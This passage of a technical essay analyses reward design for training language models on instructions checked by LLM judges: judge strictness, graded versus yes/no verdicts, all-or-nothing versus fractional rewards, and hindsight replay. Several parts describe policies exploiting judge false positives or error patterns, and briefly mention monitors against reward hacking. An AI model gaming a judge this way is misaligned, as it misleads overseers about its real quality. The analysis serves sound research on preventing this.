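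| Plain average, disputed rollouts dropped | 0.347 | 0.295 |
| Weighted by confidence | not possible | 0.330 |
| Weighted by confidence, disputed rollouts dropped | not possible | 0.364 |

Gemini's interface didn't provide the probabilities needed for weighting. With the other pair, neither change alone beat the better judge, but the two together beat it by 2.5 points. The advantage was about the same when GLM-5.3-Flash graded the responses (0.355 versus 0.332 for the best single judge).

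The method seems quite sensitive to its settings. In a smaller test with Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping the most disputed 5% of rollouts raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping only 2% lowered it to 0.273. Removing so few rollouts seems unlikely to lower the score that much, so chance differences between training runs may be large. For GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, Liu and colleagues trained each policy five times. The combined method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant.

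Two cheap judges can cost less than one expensive judge. Scoring 6,400 rollouts cost $4.46 with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, and $18.42 with GPT-4o, which produced a HealthBench score of 0.335. The pair took about twice as long per batch as GPT-4o-mini alone because the program called the two judges one after the other, but they could run in parallel.

Liu and colleagues didn't test the method on YES/NO verdicts, and the confidence weighting would need adjusting. If YES counts as 1 and NO as 0, the variance can't exceed 0.25, so even a completely undecided judge would get a weight of 0.8. On the scale from 1 to 5, the weight can fall to 0.2. Counting NO as 1 and YES as 5 would let it fall that far again.

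Dropping disputed rollouts is easier to adapt, since a dispute is one YES and one NO. But if one judge is much more lenient, many of the dropped rollouts will be real violations that only the stricter judge detected. Requiring a YES from both judges would keep those violations in training as failures, but would also produce more false negatives. Neither rule helps when both judges wrongly answer YES.

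## How strict a single YES should be

Even with a good judge, the designer has to decide how closely a response must meet a criterion to earn a YES. A low standard rewards flawed responses, but a high one denies reward to good responses whenever the judge mistakenly detects a flaw. The designer can set the standard separately for each criterion, regardless of how the verdicts are later combined.

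### One slip in twenty sentences

Suppose a response has 20 sentences, all of which address the reader, and the judge misreads 1% of sentences at random, in either direction. Under a strict criterion, one misreading is enough for a NO. The judge reads all 20 sentences correctly with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%, so it returns a false NO about 18% of the time.

The strict criterion is much better at keeping out flawed texts. A text with one slip gets a YES only if the judge misses the slip and reads the other 19 sentences correctly, which happens less than 1% of the time.

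| Sentences with a slip | Chance of YES, no slips allowed | Chance of YES, one slip allowed | Average share of sentences judged compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 83% | 94% |
| 2 | under 0.01% | 1.7% | 89% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The strict reward is almost always 0 whether a text has one slip or twenty, so a policy that cuts its slips from twenty to one gets almost no reward for the improvement. If every rollout in a group has at least one slip, their rewards will nearly always be identical and the policy won't change.

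How much strictness matters depends on how often the policy breaks the constraint. Suppose the judge is perfect, each text has 20 sentences, and the policy breaks the constraint at random in 10% of sentences. About 65% of groups of eight texts will then contain at least one flawless text. If the policy breaks the constraint in 20% of sentences, only 9% of groups will, but allowing one violation per text would raise that to 44%. A strict criterion therefore works best for a policy that already comes close to meeting it.

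### The case for a strict YES

The radiator instruction is to address the reader throughout, and a note with one third-person sentence doesn't do that, so a strict criterion matches the request. It also gives the policy a strong incentive to fix the last slip. If the reward were the share of compliant sentences, fixing one sentence in 20 would add only 0.05, which a small gain on another criterion could easily outweigh.

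Another argument is that people and judges agree less about responses that partly meet a criterion. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes how StepFun, a Chinese AI company, trained an agent that researches a question online and writes a report. The judge at first chose between "fully satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Strong models agreed less with each other, and with human experts, on "partially satisfied" than on the other two.

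StepFun therefore converted the three verdicts into two. If a criterion describes something desirable, such as citing a source for every figure, a partial verdict counts as 0, so a report that cites sources for half of its figures gets no credit for them. If the criterion describes something undesirable, such as making unsupported claims, a partial verdict counts as 1. The criterion has a negative weight, so a report with a few unsupported claims loses as much as one that is full of them.

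*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for such reports, also found that judges agreed with experts more when there were two possible verdicts instead of three. It compared three judges with nine experts, using macro F1, which averages the F1 score over the possible verdicts. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. *DRBench Pro* (2026) also reports higher agreement with two verdicts for all three of its judges.

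Part of this difference exists because two people are less likely to pick the same answer from three options than from two. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score 0.50 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. Rescaling the *ResearchRubrics* figures so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1 shrinks the difference but doesn't remove it. The figures become roughly 0.43 to 0.52 with two verdicts and 0.29 to 0.35 with three.

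Lower agreement on the middle category is also not enough to justify merging it with NO, because merging reduces the total error only if judges confuse "partially" with "not" more often than with "fully". If an expert chooses "fully" and the judge chooses "partially", the reward is wrong by 0.5 with three verdicts and by 1 with two. If the expert chooses "partially" and the judge chooses "not", merging removes an error of 0.5.

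*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared the verdicts of three judges with those of experts. The judges agreed with the experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts found that a response failed a criterion, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the experts found that it met the criterion. The researchers think this is probably because judges and experts interpret partial fulfillment differently. At those rates, most responses that meet a criterion would earn no reward.

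Other judges, however, are too lenient, including most of those that *OSReward* (2026) tested on agents that operate computers. Two thirds of all errors were unfinished tasks accepted as successes. A designer therefore needs to know whether a judge is too strict or too lenient before changing the standard for a YES.

If both errors are equally common, there is some reason to worry more about false positives. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* cites earlier work that found false positives often harm reinforcement learning more than false negatives do. But false negatives are also harmful when they follow a pattern, because a policy can learn the pattern, as *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports.

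### What a pass/fail verdict hides

The main argument for grades is that a YES or NO leaves out how well a response did. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. Suppose friendliness is scored from 0 to 10 and the cutoff is 6. A note that scores 4 gets a NO, and one that scores 8 gets a YES. If training moves those scores further from the cutoff, to 3 and 9, the verdicts stay the same.

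A third grade can make the change visible. If scores from 3.5 up to 6 count as "partly friendly", the first note drops from "partly" to "no". With only two verdicts, the friendliness reward stays the same when a bad note gets better or worse, unless the note passes the cutoff. If curter notes do better on another criterion, such as brevity, training will favor them, and the friendliness verdicts won't reflect the loss.

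Cole trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science and health questions, with a 27-billion-parameter model as the judge. For mathematics and science, the judge graded responses on seven criteria. Cole fitted a statistical model to these grades and then stretched the hidden scores around the pass mark for one criterion at a time, which gave 14 cases. None of the stretches changed the pass/fail verdicts, but all 14 changed the distribution of grades when the scale included a middle grade worth 0.5. A statistical test on 1,024 responses had at least a 96.5% chance of detecting a stretch by a factor of 1.5. That figure assumes the tester knows the exact distributions before and after the change, so a practical monitor would do worse.

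These results show that pass/fail verdicts can hide a change in quality, but they don't show how often training causes such a change. Cole constructed the stretches, and four searches of model outputs found no exact hidden change. The statistical model also failed on the health questions, which are probably closer to soft constraints than mathematics is.

Even on a continuous scale, a flattering style that raises the scores on all the criteria together can look exactly like real improvement. Cole built two hypothetical policies with identical grades whose implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Distinguishing them requires an outside check, such as people's ratings or known answers.

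Zhang, Li and colleagues tested more directly whether grades improve training. They trained two small policies on medical and science questions, using either a True/False verdict or a score from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The scores produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, but in only three of eight with the weaker Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The gains with GPT-OSS-20B were mostly small, and the largest was from 0.557 to 0.589 on a set of research questions.

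The 0-to-10 scores were not consistently more accurate than the True/False verdicts. The researchers think the scores helped because they produced fewer ties between rollouts. In these experiments, each reward averaged the verdicts on a list of criteria, so only about 3% to 8% of groups were unanimous even with True/False verdicts. A True/False reward based on one criterion has only two possible values, so scores may help more there.

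### Three grades or a hundred

Weng and colleagues have the judge answer "yes", "part" or "no" on each criterion, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and take the weighted average. Their code checks for hard constraints still return only 0 or 1. Training a 7B model with these graded verdicts alone raised its IFEval score from 57.1% to 64.7% and its score on WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing, from 50.4 to 57.9. Using a single score from 0 to 10 for the whole response as the reward instead gave 64.6% and 53.2. For writing, judging specific criteria seems to have mattered more than a finer scale. The comparison didn't include plain YES/NO verdicts, so it doesn't show how much "part" contributed.

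In checklist training, Viswanathan and colleagues score each criterion from 0 to 100. A single score on such a fine scale varies a lot from call to call, so they average 25 sampled scores. Grading their dataset this way took 92 hours on eight GPUs. Using five samples took 40 hours and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with an increasing number of constraints, the gains were less consistent with fewer samples, especially for constraints on content and situation.

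*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) adapted this judge prompt for GRPO. An optimal response scores 100, one with room for minor improvements scores 75, and one with at most one minor inaccuracy scores 50. However, a response must score 0 if any element "critically undermines" the criterion. A text with one third-person sentence could reasonably score 75, 50 or 0, depending on how serious the judge thinks the slip is, so a graded scale still needs a rule about which flaws require a 0.

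The two projects use the scores differently, which affects how much noise matters. Viswanathan and colleagues use them only to choose the better of two responses, and they keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one criterion. GRPO uses every difference, however small. If seven rollouts score 90 and one scores 91, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the 91 gets an advantage of +2.65. A one-point difference on a 100-point scale is probably noise, but it gets the same advantage as a single YES among seven NOs. Weng and colleagues avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation.

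A fine scale can also make large differences look small. Yu and colleagues note that when a score measures how closely two texts match, a response with one mistake and a response with ten can both score above 0.9. They therefore stretch the scores on each criterion within a group. For example, if three rollouts all pass the mark with scores of 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98, their scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

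For most soft constraints, three grades seem a better starting point than a hundred. They separate a near miss from a complete failure without requiring dozens of samples. The evidence is thin, though, because none of these projects compared the two scales using the same criteria and judge.

### Ways of moving the bar

A designer who keeps YES/NO verdicts can still make them stricter or more lenient. The table uses the earlier judge, which misreads 1% of sentences at random. It shows the false NO rate for a 20-sentence text with no slips and the false YES rate for a text with one slip, which the instruction doesn't allow.

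| What a YES requires | False NO | False YES |
|---|---|---|
| Wording: every sentence complies | 18% | 0.8% |
| Wording: most sentences comply | about 0% | about 100% |
| Tolerance: at most one slip | 1.7% | 83% |
| Votes: YES in all of three calls | 45% | under 0.01% |
| Votes: YES in two of three calls | 9% | 0.02% |
| Votes: YES in one of three calls | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Threshold: probability of YES above 0.9 | 100% | 0% |
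| Threshold: probability of YES above 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

The votes and thresholds all use the strict wording. The last two rows assume that the judge's probability of a YES equals the share of YES verdicts it would give over many calls. That share is 0.82 for the flawless text and 0.008 for the other text.

Judges are sensitive to how a rule is worded. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), changing safety rules from strict to lenient wording flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts across four judges, and at least 99% of those flips were from unsafe to safe. Defining what counts as a flaw is safer than telling the judge to be strict or lenient in general. In *SLMJury* (2026), telling Llama-3.1-8B to "give partial credit" reduced its performance by 10.2%, because it began accepting wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. A strict prompt reduced Phi-4-mini's performance by 11.9% when it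 had room to reason at length, because it began rejecting correct answers. The best judges hardly changed.

Zhang, Li and colleagues added a more precise instruction to the prompt, in two versions. The conservative version counts a requirement as met only when it is "directly observable in the response". The permissive version also accepts requirements that the response as a whole reasonably supports. Running both versions on the same sample is an easy way to find borderline responses, which people can then label.

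Clearer wording won't necessarily set the right threshold for a YES. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a procedure for clarifying criteria made judges agree more with each other about summaries, but no more with human experts.

The criterion can state a tolerance, such as "At most one sentence may depart from the second person." This is easy to understand, but it requires the judge to count, which judges do badly. The judge could instead list the sentences that depart from the second person, and code could count them. A fixed allowance is more generous to a short text than to a long one, so a share such as 5% may be fairer. With either kind of allowance, the policy has no incentive to fix slips that fall within it.

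Zhang, Li and colleagues also tell the judge in its prompt that a response doesn't have to include every example a criterion lists after "such as". This prevents a false NO when a criterion mentions side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation" and the response mentions only cramps.

**Probability threshold.** For a judge that answers in one word, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) defines the probability of a YES as

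*p*(YES) = probability of all YES tokens / (probability of all YES tokens + probability of all NO tokens)

The probability of YES is the total probability of variants such as "Yes" and "YES", divided by the total probability of all YES and NO tokens. Xie and colleagues count 0.5 or more as a YES. Raising this threshold reduces false positives and lowering it reduces false negatives, without any extra calls to the judge. If the judge reasons before answering, the reasoning often already determines the verdict, so the probability may be close to 0 or 1 and the threshold may make little difference.

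The 0.9 row shows why it is risky to choose a threshold without labels, since a judge that is right about 99% of sentences would reject every flawless text. Real texts vary in length and difficulty, so no threshold will separate passing texts from failing ones as neatly as 0.5 does here. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a better procedure for judges that look for cheating. The researchers chose the cutoff, on a scale from 0 to 10, that gave a 5% false positive rate on a separate validation set. For a soft constraint, a designer could collect 200 responses labeled as failing and choose the threshold that 10 of them exceed.

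ZeroGUI, a method for training agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires a unanimous YES from several queries. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), this greatly reduces false positives. In the example, however, requiring unanimity gives a false NO to 45% of flawless texts.

Passing a response if at least one of three calls returns YES looks like the best of the voting rules for this judge, but only because its false positives are so rare. A failing response that gets a YES on 30% of calls would pass 66% of the time under that rule, compared with 22% under a majority vote and 3% under unanimity.

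### Choosing the bar for each type of criterion

For safety and format conditions, a single violation usually makes the response unacceptable, so the standard should be strict. A note that gives one dangerous instruction is still dangerous even if the other 19 sentences are fine. A partial verdict should count as a failure, as in StepFun's mapping. If a judge has to check such a condition, it is reasonable to use a high threshold or require a unanimous vote and accept some false negatives, as long as the judge doesn't consistently reject the same kind of good response.

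For a style that applies throughout a text, such as the second person, the reward can start out partial and become strict later. While most groups contain no flawless rollout, the reward could be the share of sentences that comply. Once most groups contain at least one flawless rollout, requiring every sentence to comply for a YES creates a stronger incentive to fix the remaining slips. The designer should then measure the judge's errors again, because a stricter standard can also teach the policy to avoid whatever the judge wrongly rejects.

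The rule "any flaw means NO" is unclear for qualities that vary by degree, such as friendliness or humor, because people don't agree on the point at which a response stops being friendly. Three grades suit these criteria better, preferably with a short description and an example of each. If the reward has to be YES or NO, people should label a sample of responses, and the designer should choose the threshold that best matches the majority's labels.

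## Combining verdicts on several constraints

Most instructions contain several constraints, so the training program has to combine several verdicts into one reward. It can give a reward only if every verdict is YES, give a separate reward for each YES, or combine the two rules. Published comparisons of these methods contradict each other, and most of the differences they report are small.

### Product, average and mixture

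If each YES counts as 1 and each NO as 0, the all-or-nothing reward is the product of the verdicts and the fractional reward is their average. With *n* criteria, a single NO makes the product 0 but lowers the average by only 1/*n*. He et al. also tried a mixed reward, the average of these two rewards. With six criteria, a response earns 1 for six YESes and 0.42 for five. Dash et al. use a more general version in one of their methods, where full success earns 1 and anything less earns the fractional reward multiplied by a constant. A constant of 0.5 gives the same mixed reward.

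The three rules differ most in how they treat a near miss. Suppose a prompt has six criteria, the judge makes no mistakes, and the policy writes eight rollouts of varying quality. GRPO gives them these advantages:

| Criteria met | Rollouts | All-or-nothing | Fractional | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1 | +2.65 | +1.81 | +2.56 |
| 5 of 6 | 2 | −0.38 | +0.77 | 0.00 |
| 4 of 6 | 3 | −0.38 | −0.26 | −0.37 |
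| 3 of 6 | 2 | −0.38 | −1.29 | −0.73 |

The all-or-nothing reward lowers the probability of a near miss and the worst rollout equally. The fractional reward raises the probability of the near miss, including its mistakes. If the group had no flawless rollout, the all-or-nothing reward would produce no update. The mixed reward would then give the same advantages as the fractional one, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.5.

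Fractional rewards have a weakness that Zhang and colleagues call ambiguity. A radiator note that omits the warning about hot water and a note that runs over the word limit both score 5/6, so the reward doesn't distinguish the two failures. The policy can also neglect a difficult criterion and make up the lost reward on an easier one.

### Six verdicts from an imperfect judge

Judges do make mistakes, and the two rules pass those mistakes on differently. GPT-OSS-20B had a sensitivity of 0.873 and a specificity of 0.717 on single criteria in the measurements described earlier. Suppose these rates apply to all six criteria and the errors are independent. A flawless response gets six YESes with probability

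0.873⁶ ≈ 0.44

so it earns nothing more than half the time. A response that fails one criterion gets six YESes if the judge misses the failure and makes no other mistake:

0.873⁵ × 0.283 ≈ 0.14

Under the fractional reward, the flawless response earns 0.873 on average and the near miss earns (5 × 0.873 + 0.283)/6 ≈ 0.775.

| Criteria failed | All-or-nothing | Fractional | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
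| 0 | 0.443 | 0.873 | 0.658 |
| 1 | 0.144 | 0.775 | 0.459 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.676 | 0.361 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.578 | 0.297 |

The gap in reward between the flawless response and the near miss, shown in the first two rows, is 0.30 under the all-or-nothing rule and 0.10 under the fractional one. But the all-or-nothing reward also varies much more when the judge rereads the same response. Its standard deviation is 0.50 for the flawless response and 0.35 for the near miss, compared with about 0.14 for both under the fractional rule. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the difference between the two rewards gives 0.49 under either rule, so neither is clearly better for distinguishing a flawless response from a near miss.

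The all-or-nothing and fractional rewards fail in different ways. The all-or-nothing reward ranks the flawless response above the near miss 38% of the time, reverses them 8% of the time, and otherwise produces a tie. The fractional reward ranks them correctly 54% of the time and reverses them 17% of the time. It produces fewer ties, but when it does rank one response above the other, it is wrong more often.

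The number of criteria slightly affects how the two rewards compare. With two criteria, the gap relative to the noise is 0.85 for the all-or-nothing reward and 0.81 for the fractional one. With ten, the values are 0.34 and 0.39.

The two rewards differ much more among flawed responses. Fixing one of three failures raises the all-or-nothing reward by 0.03 on average, but it raises the fractional reward by 0.10, the same amount as fixing the last failure. This matters when a policy rarely meets every criterion. The next table shows how often all eight rollouts in a group earn an all-or-nothing reward of 0, assuming that each rollout meets each criterion independently with the probability in the first column.

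| Chance of meeting each criterion | Rollouts that meet all six | Groups with no reward, perfect judge | Groups with no reward, this judge | Rewarded rollouts that really meet all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 88% | 74% | 19% |
| 70% | 12% | 37% | 38% | 46% |
| 80% | 26% | 9% | 19% | 63% |
| 90% | 53% | 0.2% | 6% | 81% |

In the top row, the imperfect judge leaves fewer groups without a reward than a perfect one would, but this isn't an advantage because four out of five rewards go to responses that fail at least one constraint. In every row, the fractional reward gives all eight rollouts the same score in fewer than 1 in 1,000 groups.

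The judge's errors are probably not independent across criteria. If its false negatives always fell on the same responses, a flawless response could get six YESes up to 87% of the time, compared with 44% if errors were independent. With independent errors, the judge would need a sensitivity of 98.3% on each criterion to give a flawless response six YESes 90% of the time.

Checking hard constraints with code also helps. The training set used by Zhang and colleagues has an average of 4.5 hard and 2.7 soft constraints per prompt. If code checks the hard ones without error, a response that meets every constraint can be wrongly rejected only when the judge errs on a soft one, and it earns the all-or-nothing reward about 69% of the time.

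### What averaging gains and what it costs

Dash and colleagues study this trade-off mathematically. They define the ideal reward as true success on every criterion and ask how closely the policy update from a noisy reward matches the update from the ideal reward. They compare a fractional reward, built from separate verdicts, with a single YES or NO on the whole response.

Averaging reduces noise because independent errors partly cancel. With *n* criteria, the variance of the fractional reward is at most 1/(4*n*), or 0.042 for six criteria, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict. However, averaging also gives a positive reward to a response that meets only some of the criteria, even though the ideal reward is 0.

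Let *p* and *q* be the judge's sensitivity and specificity on whole responses, and *p*′ and *q*′ the same rates on single criteria. On a flawless response, the fractional reward gives an update at least as close to the ideal whenever *p*′ ≥ *p*. On a flawed response that meets a share Δ of its criteria, it does so if

(1 − *q*′ + (*p*′ + *q*′ − 1)Δ)² + 1/(4*n*) ≤ 1 − *q*

The expression in the large parentheses is the flawed response's average fractional reward. Its square is the error from rewarding an incomplete response, and 1/(4*n*) is an upper limit on the error from noise. The right side is the error of the whole-response verdict, which is how often the judge approves a flawed response.

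The condition for flawless responses holds easily with GPT-OSS-20B, whose sensitivity was much higher on single criteria than on whole responses. For flawed responses, it depends on how many criteria they meet. If a response meets two of six, the left side is 0.27 and the right side is 0.34, so the condition holds. If it meets five of six, the left side is 0.64 and the condition fails. Averaging over a longer list would remove more noise, but it wouldn't remove the reward for incomplete work. If the response still met five sixths of the criteria, the squared term alone would be 0.60, so the condition would still fail.

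Dash and colleagues report that a simpler condition, which ignores noise, holds for 81.5% of their samples. With their error rates, a flawed response can satisfy that condition only if it meets less than a tenth of its constraints. The 81.5% must therefore consist of flawless responses and ones that met almost no constraints, such as failures on prompts with a single constraint. We can learn little from this figure about responses that miss only a few constraints on a long list.

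Training can still succeed when the condition isn't met. The formula counts an undeserved bonus as an error even if every rollout gets the same one, but GRPO removes such a bonus by subtracting the group's average reward.

The theorem doesn't cover the product of separate verdicts, but the same measure of error applies to it. In the six-criterion example, the expected squared error on a flawless response is 0.56 for the all-or-nothing reward and 0.03 for the fractional one. On a near miss, the errors are 0.14 and 0.62, respectively. The all-or-nothing reward's error comes mostly from giving no reward to flawless responses, while the fractional reward's error comes mostly from rewarding near misses.

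The theory predicts that separate verdicts help most when the judge's whole-response verdicts are noisy. The training results described earlier are consistent with this, since separate verdicts helped with GPT-OSS-20B but not with the larger GPT-OSS-120B. That experiment changed both the judge's question and the rule for partial credit, so it doesn't show how much averaging contributed.

### Three comparisons that disagree

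He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick with each of the three rewards and scored the results on AdvancedIF. The figures are percentages.

| Reward | Complex single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Mixed | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

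The paper ranks the mixed reward in the middle, but the three category scores in the mixed row average 52.8, which would put it last. The printed average is identical to the row's single-turn score, so one of the two is probably a copying error. If the average is right, the single-turn score should be 64.3.

The fractional row is also odd. That model scored 11 points below the starting model on single-turn instructions but 8 points above the all-or-nothing model on multi-turn ones. The two scores may have been swapped, since the row would then fit the others much better, but this is only a guess. The average also gives the three categories equal weight, although the multi-turn category has 736 of the 1,645 dialogues. If every dialogue counted equally, the scores as printed would be 57.3% for the all-or-nothing reward and 55.3% for the fractional one, which reduces the all-or-nothing reward's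 lead from four and a half points to two.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with three smaller models and seven benchmarks. The fractional reward did better in 17 of 21 comparisons and scored 0.7 points higher on average across all 21. *Rubrics to Tokens* then compared the same two rewards, using the same training data and the same three starting models. The all-or-nothing reward did better in 9 of its 12 comparisons of how often a response met every constraint.

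The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the three benchmarks that both papers used.

| Benchmark | Zhang and colleagues, all-or-nothing | Zhang and colleagues, fractional | *Rubrics to Tokens*, all-or-nothing | *Rubrics to Tokens*, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.7 | 78.6 |
| IFBench | 31.1 | 31.6 | 32.0 | 28.2 |
| MulDimIF | 72.2 | 73.5 | 69.4 | 66.7 |

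On IFEval, the same all-or-nothing reward produced scores 3.5 points apart in the two papers, while scores for the two rewards within each paper differed by only 1.1 points. Some of the variation comes from testing, since the untrained model's scores also differ between the papers (72.6% and 69.7%). Zhang and colleagues averaged five evaluations of each trained model, which reduces randomness from testing but not from training. A lead of about one point is therefore weak evidence for either rule.

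The largest differences in *Rubrics to Tokens* were for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 76.2% on IFEval with the all-or-nothing reward and 68.2% with the fractional one, below its starting score of 70.6%. Partway through the fractional run, the share of successful rollouts dropped sharply and the policy began choosing words much more randomly. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with a fractional reward and reached 79.1%, so this collapse isn't inevitable.

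### Replaying a failure as a success

Both plain rewards waste some of what the verdicts reveal. If a note meets five of six constraints, the judge and the code know which one it missed, but the optimizer only receives 0 or 5/6. Zhang and colleagues use that information in a method called Hindsight instruction Replay:

1. The policy writes six responses to the full instruction, and each earns an all-or-nothing reward.
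2. The program picks two of the failed responses. It prefers those that met many constraints and those in which the policy was least certain of its next words. The weight on constraints met grows by 5% per training step, so the choice shifts from unusual responses to near misses.
3. For each of these responses, the program rewrites the instruction, removing the constraints that the response didn't meet.
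4. The response now meets everything in its instruction and earns a reward of 1.
5. The optimizer trains on all six original pairs of instruction and response, plus the two rewritten pairs.

Suppose a radiator note does everything asked except stay under 100 words. It gets a reward of 0 when paired with the original instruction, and 1 when paired with the same instruction without the word limit. Only the word limit differs between the two pairs, so the policy gets a much clearer indication of what went wrong. It also gets some positive examples from a group in which every rollout failed.

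With this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 81.0% on IFEval, compared with 77.3% for the fractional reward and 76.2% for the all-or-nothing reward. The method beat both in all 21 comparisons and led the fractional reward by an average of 3.2 points, more than four times the average difference between the two plain rewards. Replaying randomly selected failed responses gave 79.5% on IFEval, so most of the gain came from the replay rather than from how the responses were selected.

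The method depends on correct verdicts. If the judge gives a YES to a constraint that the response failed, the constraint stays in the rewritten instruction and the policy gets a full reward for breaking it. With an ordinary all-or-nothing reward, a mistaken YES leads to a reward only when every other verdict is also YES, but with replay it can do so for any failed response that the method selects. Code checked more than 60% of the constraints in this experiment, so the risk would be greater for instructions made up mostly of soft constraints.

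*Rubrics to Tokens* instead locates the failure within the response. A separate small model estimates how relevant each token is to each constraint, and the optimizer adjusts the relevant tokens more. For example, if the response contains a forbidden word, most of the penalty falls on that word and its neighbors. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 79.7% to 82.3% with the all-or-nothing reward and from 78.6% to 81.2% with the fractional one. In a run with Qwen3-4B, it added 8.5% to the GPU time.

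This method should work well for a single third-person sentence, which has a clear location. It probably helps less with a friendly tone, which depends on the whole text, because it doesn't distinguish between tokens that are equally relevant.

### When partial credit stalls learning

A fractional reward can also hinder a policy's learning when one constraint is much easier than another. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary requests with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. Every prompt in a given dataset had the same two constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

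Both rewards tended to work well when the model began with similar success rates on the two constraints. When it began noticeably better at one, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier constraint, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both.

The explanation starts from how policy-gradient training distributes probability. In a simplified model, the push toward an output is its current probability multiplied by its advantage, here its reward minus the average. Suppose 40% of responses meet only the easier constraint, 1% meet both, and the rest meet neither. With partial credit, the average reward is 0.21, and the pushes are:

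easier constraint only: 0.40 × (0.5 − 0.21) = 0.116

both constraints: 0.01 × (1 − 0.21) = 0.008

The half-correct responses get about fifteen times the push that fully correct ones get, because they are more common. As they replace the others, most groups contain only rewards of 0.5, and the policy stops changing. With the all-or-nothing reward, the average reward is 0.01, so half-correct responses get a slight push down (−0.004) and fully correct ones get a push up (0.010).

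Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if fully correct outputs are rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and outputs that have nothing in common. The effect is less clear when half-correct and fully correct outputs resemble each other, as two radiator notes would, because learning to write one can help the policy write the other. Partial credit then need not slow learning.

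The all-or-nothing reward also depends on luck when success is rare. At a success rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a fully correct rollout. In the paper, the model quickly learned some pairs of constraints with very different starting rates when given partial credit, even though the all-or-nothing reward failed on them. Unequal starting rates are therefore a warning sign, but they don't settle which reward to use.

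### All-or-nothing with short lists

An all-or-nothing reward can work well in a large training run if the lists of criteria are short and the prompts are neither too easy nor impossible. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters. In the instruction-following stage, a response earned a reward only if it met every criterion. Code checked some of the criteria, and a judge checked the rest.

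About 14,000 of the prompts had two to six constraints each, all checkable by code. Another 13,000 were conversations with an average of 2.7 criteria. The researchers dropped prompts that the policy passed more than 80% of the time and those that a stronger model couldn't pass in four attempts. They sampled 16 rollouts per prompt. At a success rate of 5%, 56% of groups of 16 contain at least one success, compared with 34% of groups of eight.

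Over 90 training steps, the AdvancedIF score rose from 45.5% to 62.9%, and the score on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversations, rose from 31.1% to 55.8%. The all-or-nothing reward can therefore work at this scale, but Chang and colleagues don't report a run with a fractional reward, so we can't tell which works better.

They limited the criteria to things the response had to do. When they added optional criteria, for a total of around ten per prompt, the policy began writing long, repetitive responses to cover as many as possible. With only the necessary criteria, its final responses became shorter during training. An all-or-nothing reward makes every criterion compulsory, so optional ones don't belong on the list.

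### What could reconcile the results

How a test is scored doesn't explain much about whether the all-or-nothing or the fractional reward does better. One explanation He and colleagues offer for their result is that their test, like the all-or-nothing reward, requires every criterion to be met. But all seven benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison were also scored that way, and the fractional reward did slightly better there. *Rubrics to Tokens* also reports the share of individual constraints met, which should favor the fractional reward, yet the all-or-nothing reward did better in six of nine comparisons.

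The policy's initial pass rate must matter in extreme cases, since an all-or-nothing reward provides no learning signal if no rollout earns it, but it doesn't explain these results. The three models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment began at 36%, 51% and 57% on MulDimIF, which also supplied some of their training data. If sparse rewards were the main problem, the fractional reward should have helped the weakest model most. Its average lead was 0.6 points for that model and 0.8 for each of the others. In *Rubrics to Tokens*, the weakest model was the one that did worst with the fractional reward. Zhang and colleagues' models probably all succeeded often enough for the all-or-nothing reward to work.

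The papers with different results also used similar numbers of constraints. AdvancedIF averages six to ten criteria per dialogue, depending on the category, and the training set that the other two papers share averages about seven. In the two-constraint experiments by Shang and colleagues, the outcome depended on which constraints they paired.

He and colleagues had a judge check every criterion, including those that code could have checked, so false negatives should have hurt the all-or-nothing reward most in their experiment. Yet that is where it had its clearest win. They suggest that the fractional reward may be noisier because the judge makes mistakes on individual criteria. But the all-or-nothing reward depends on the same verdicts, and a single false negative reduces it to zero. False positives may explain the result better. Fooling the judge on one criterion always raises a fractional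 reward, but it raises an all-or-nothing reward only if the judge also approves everything else.

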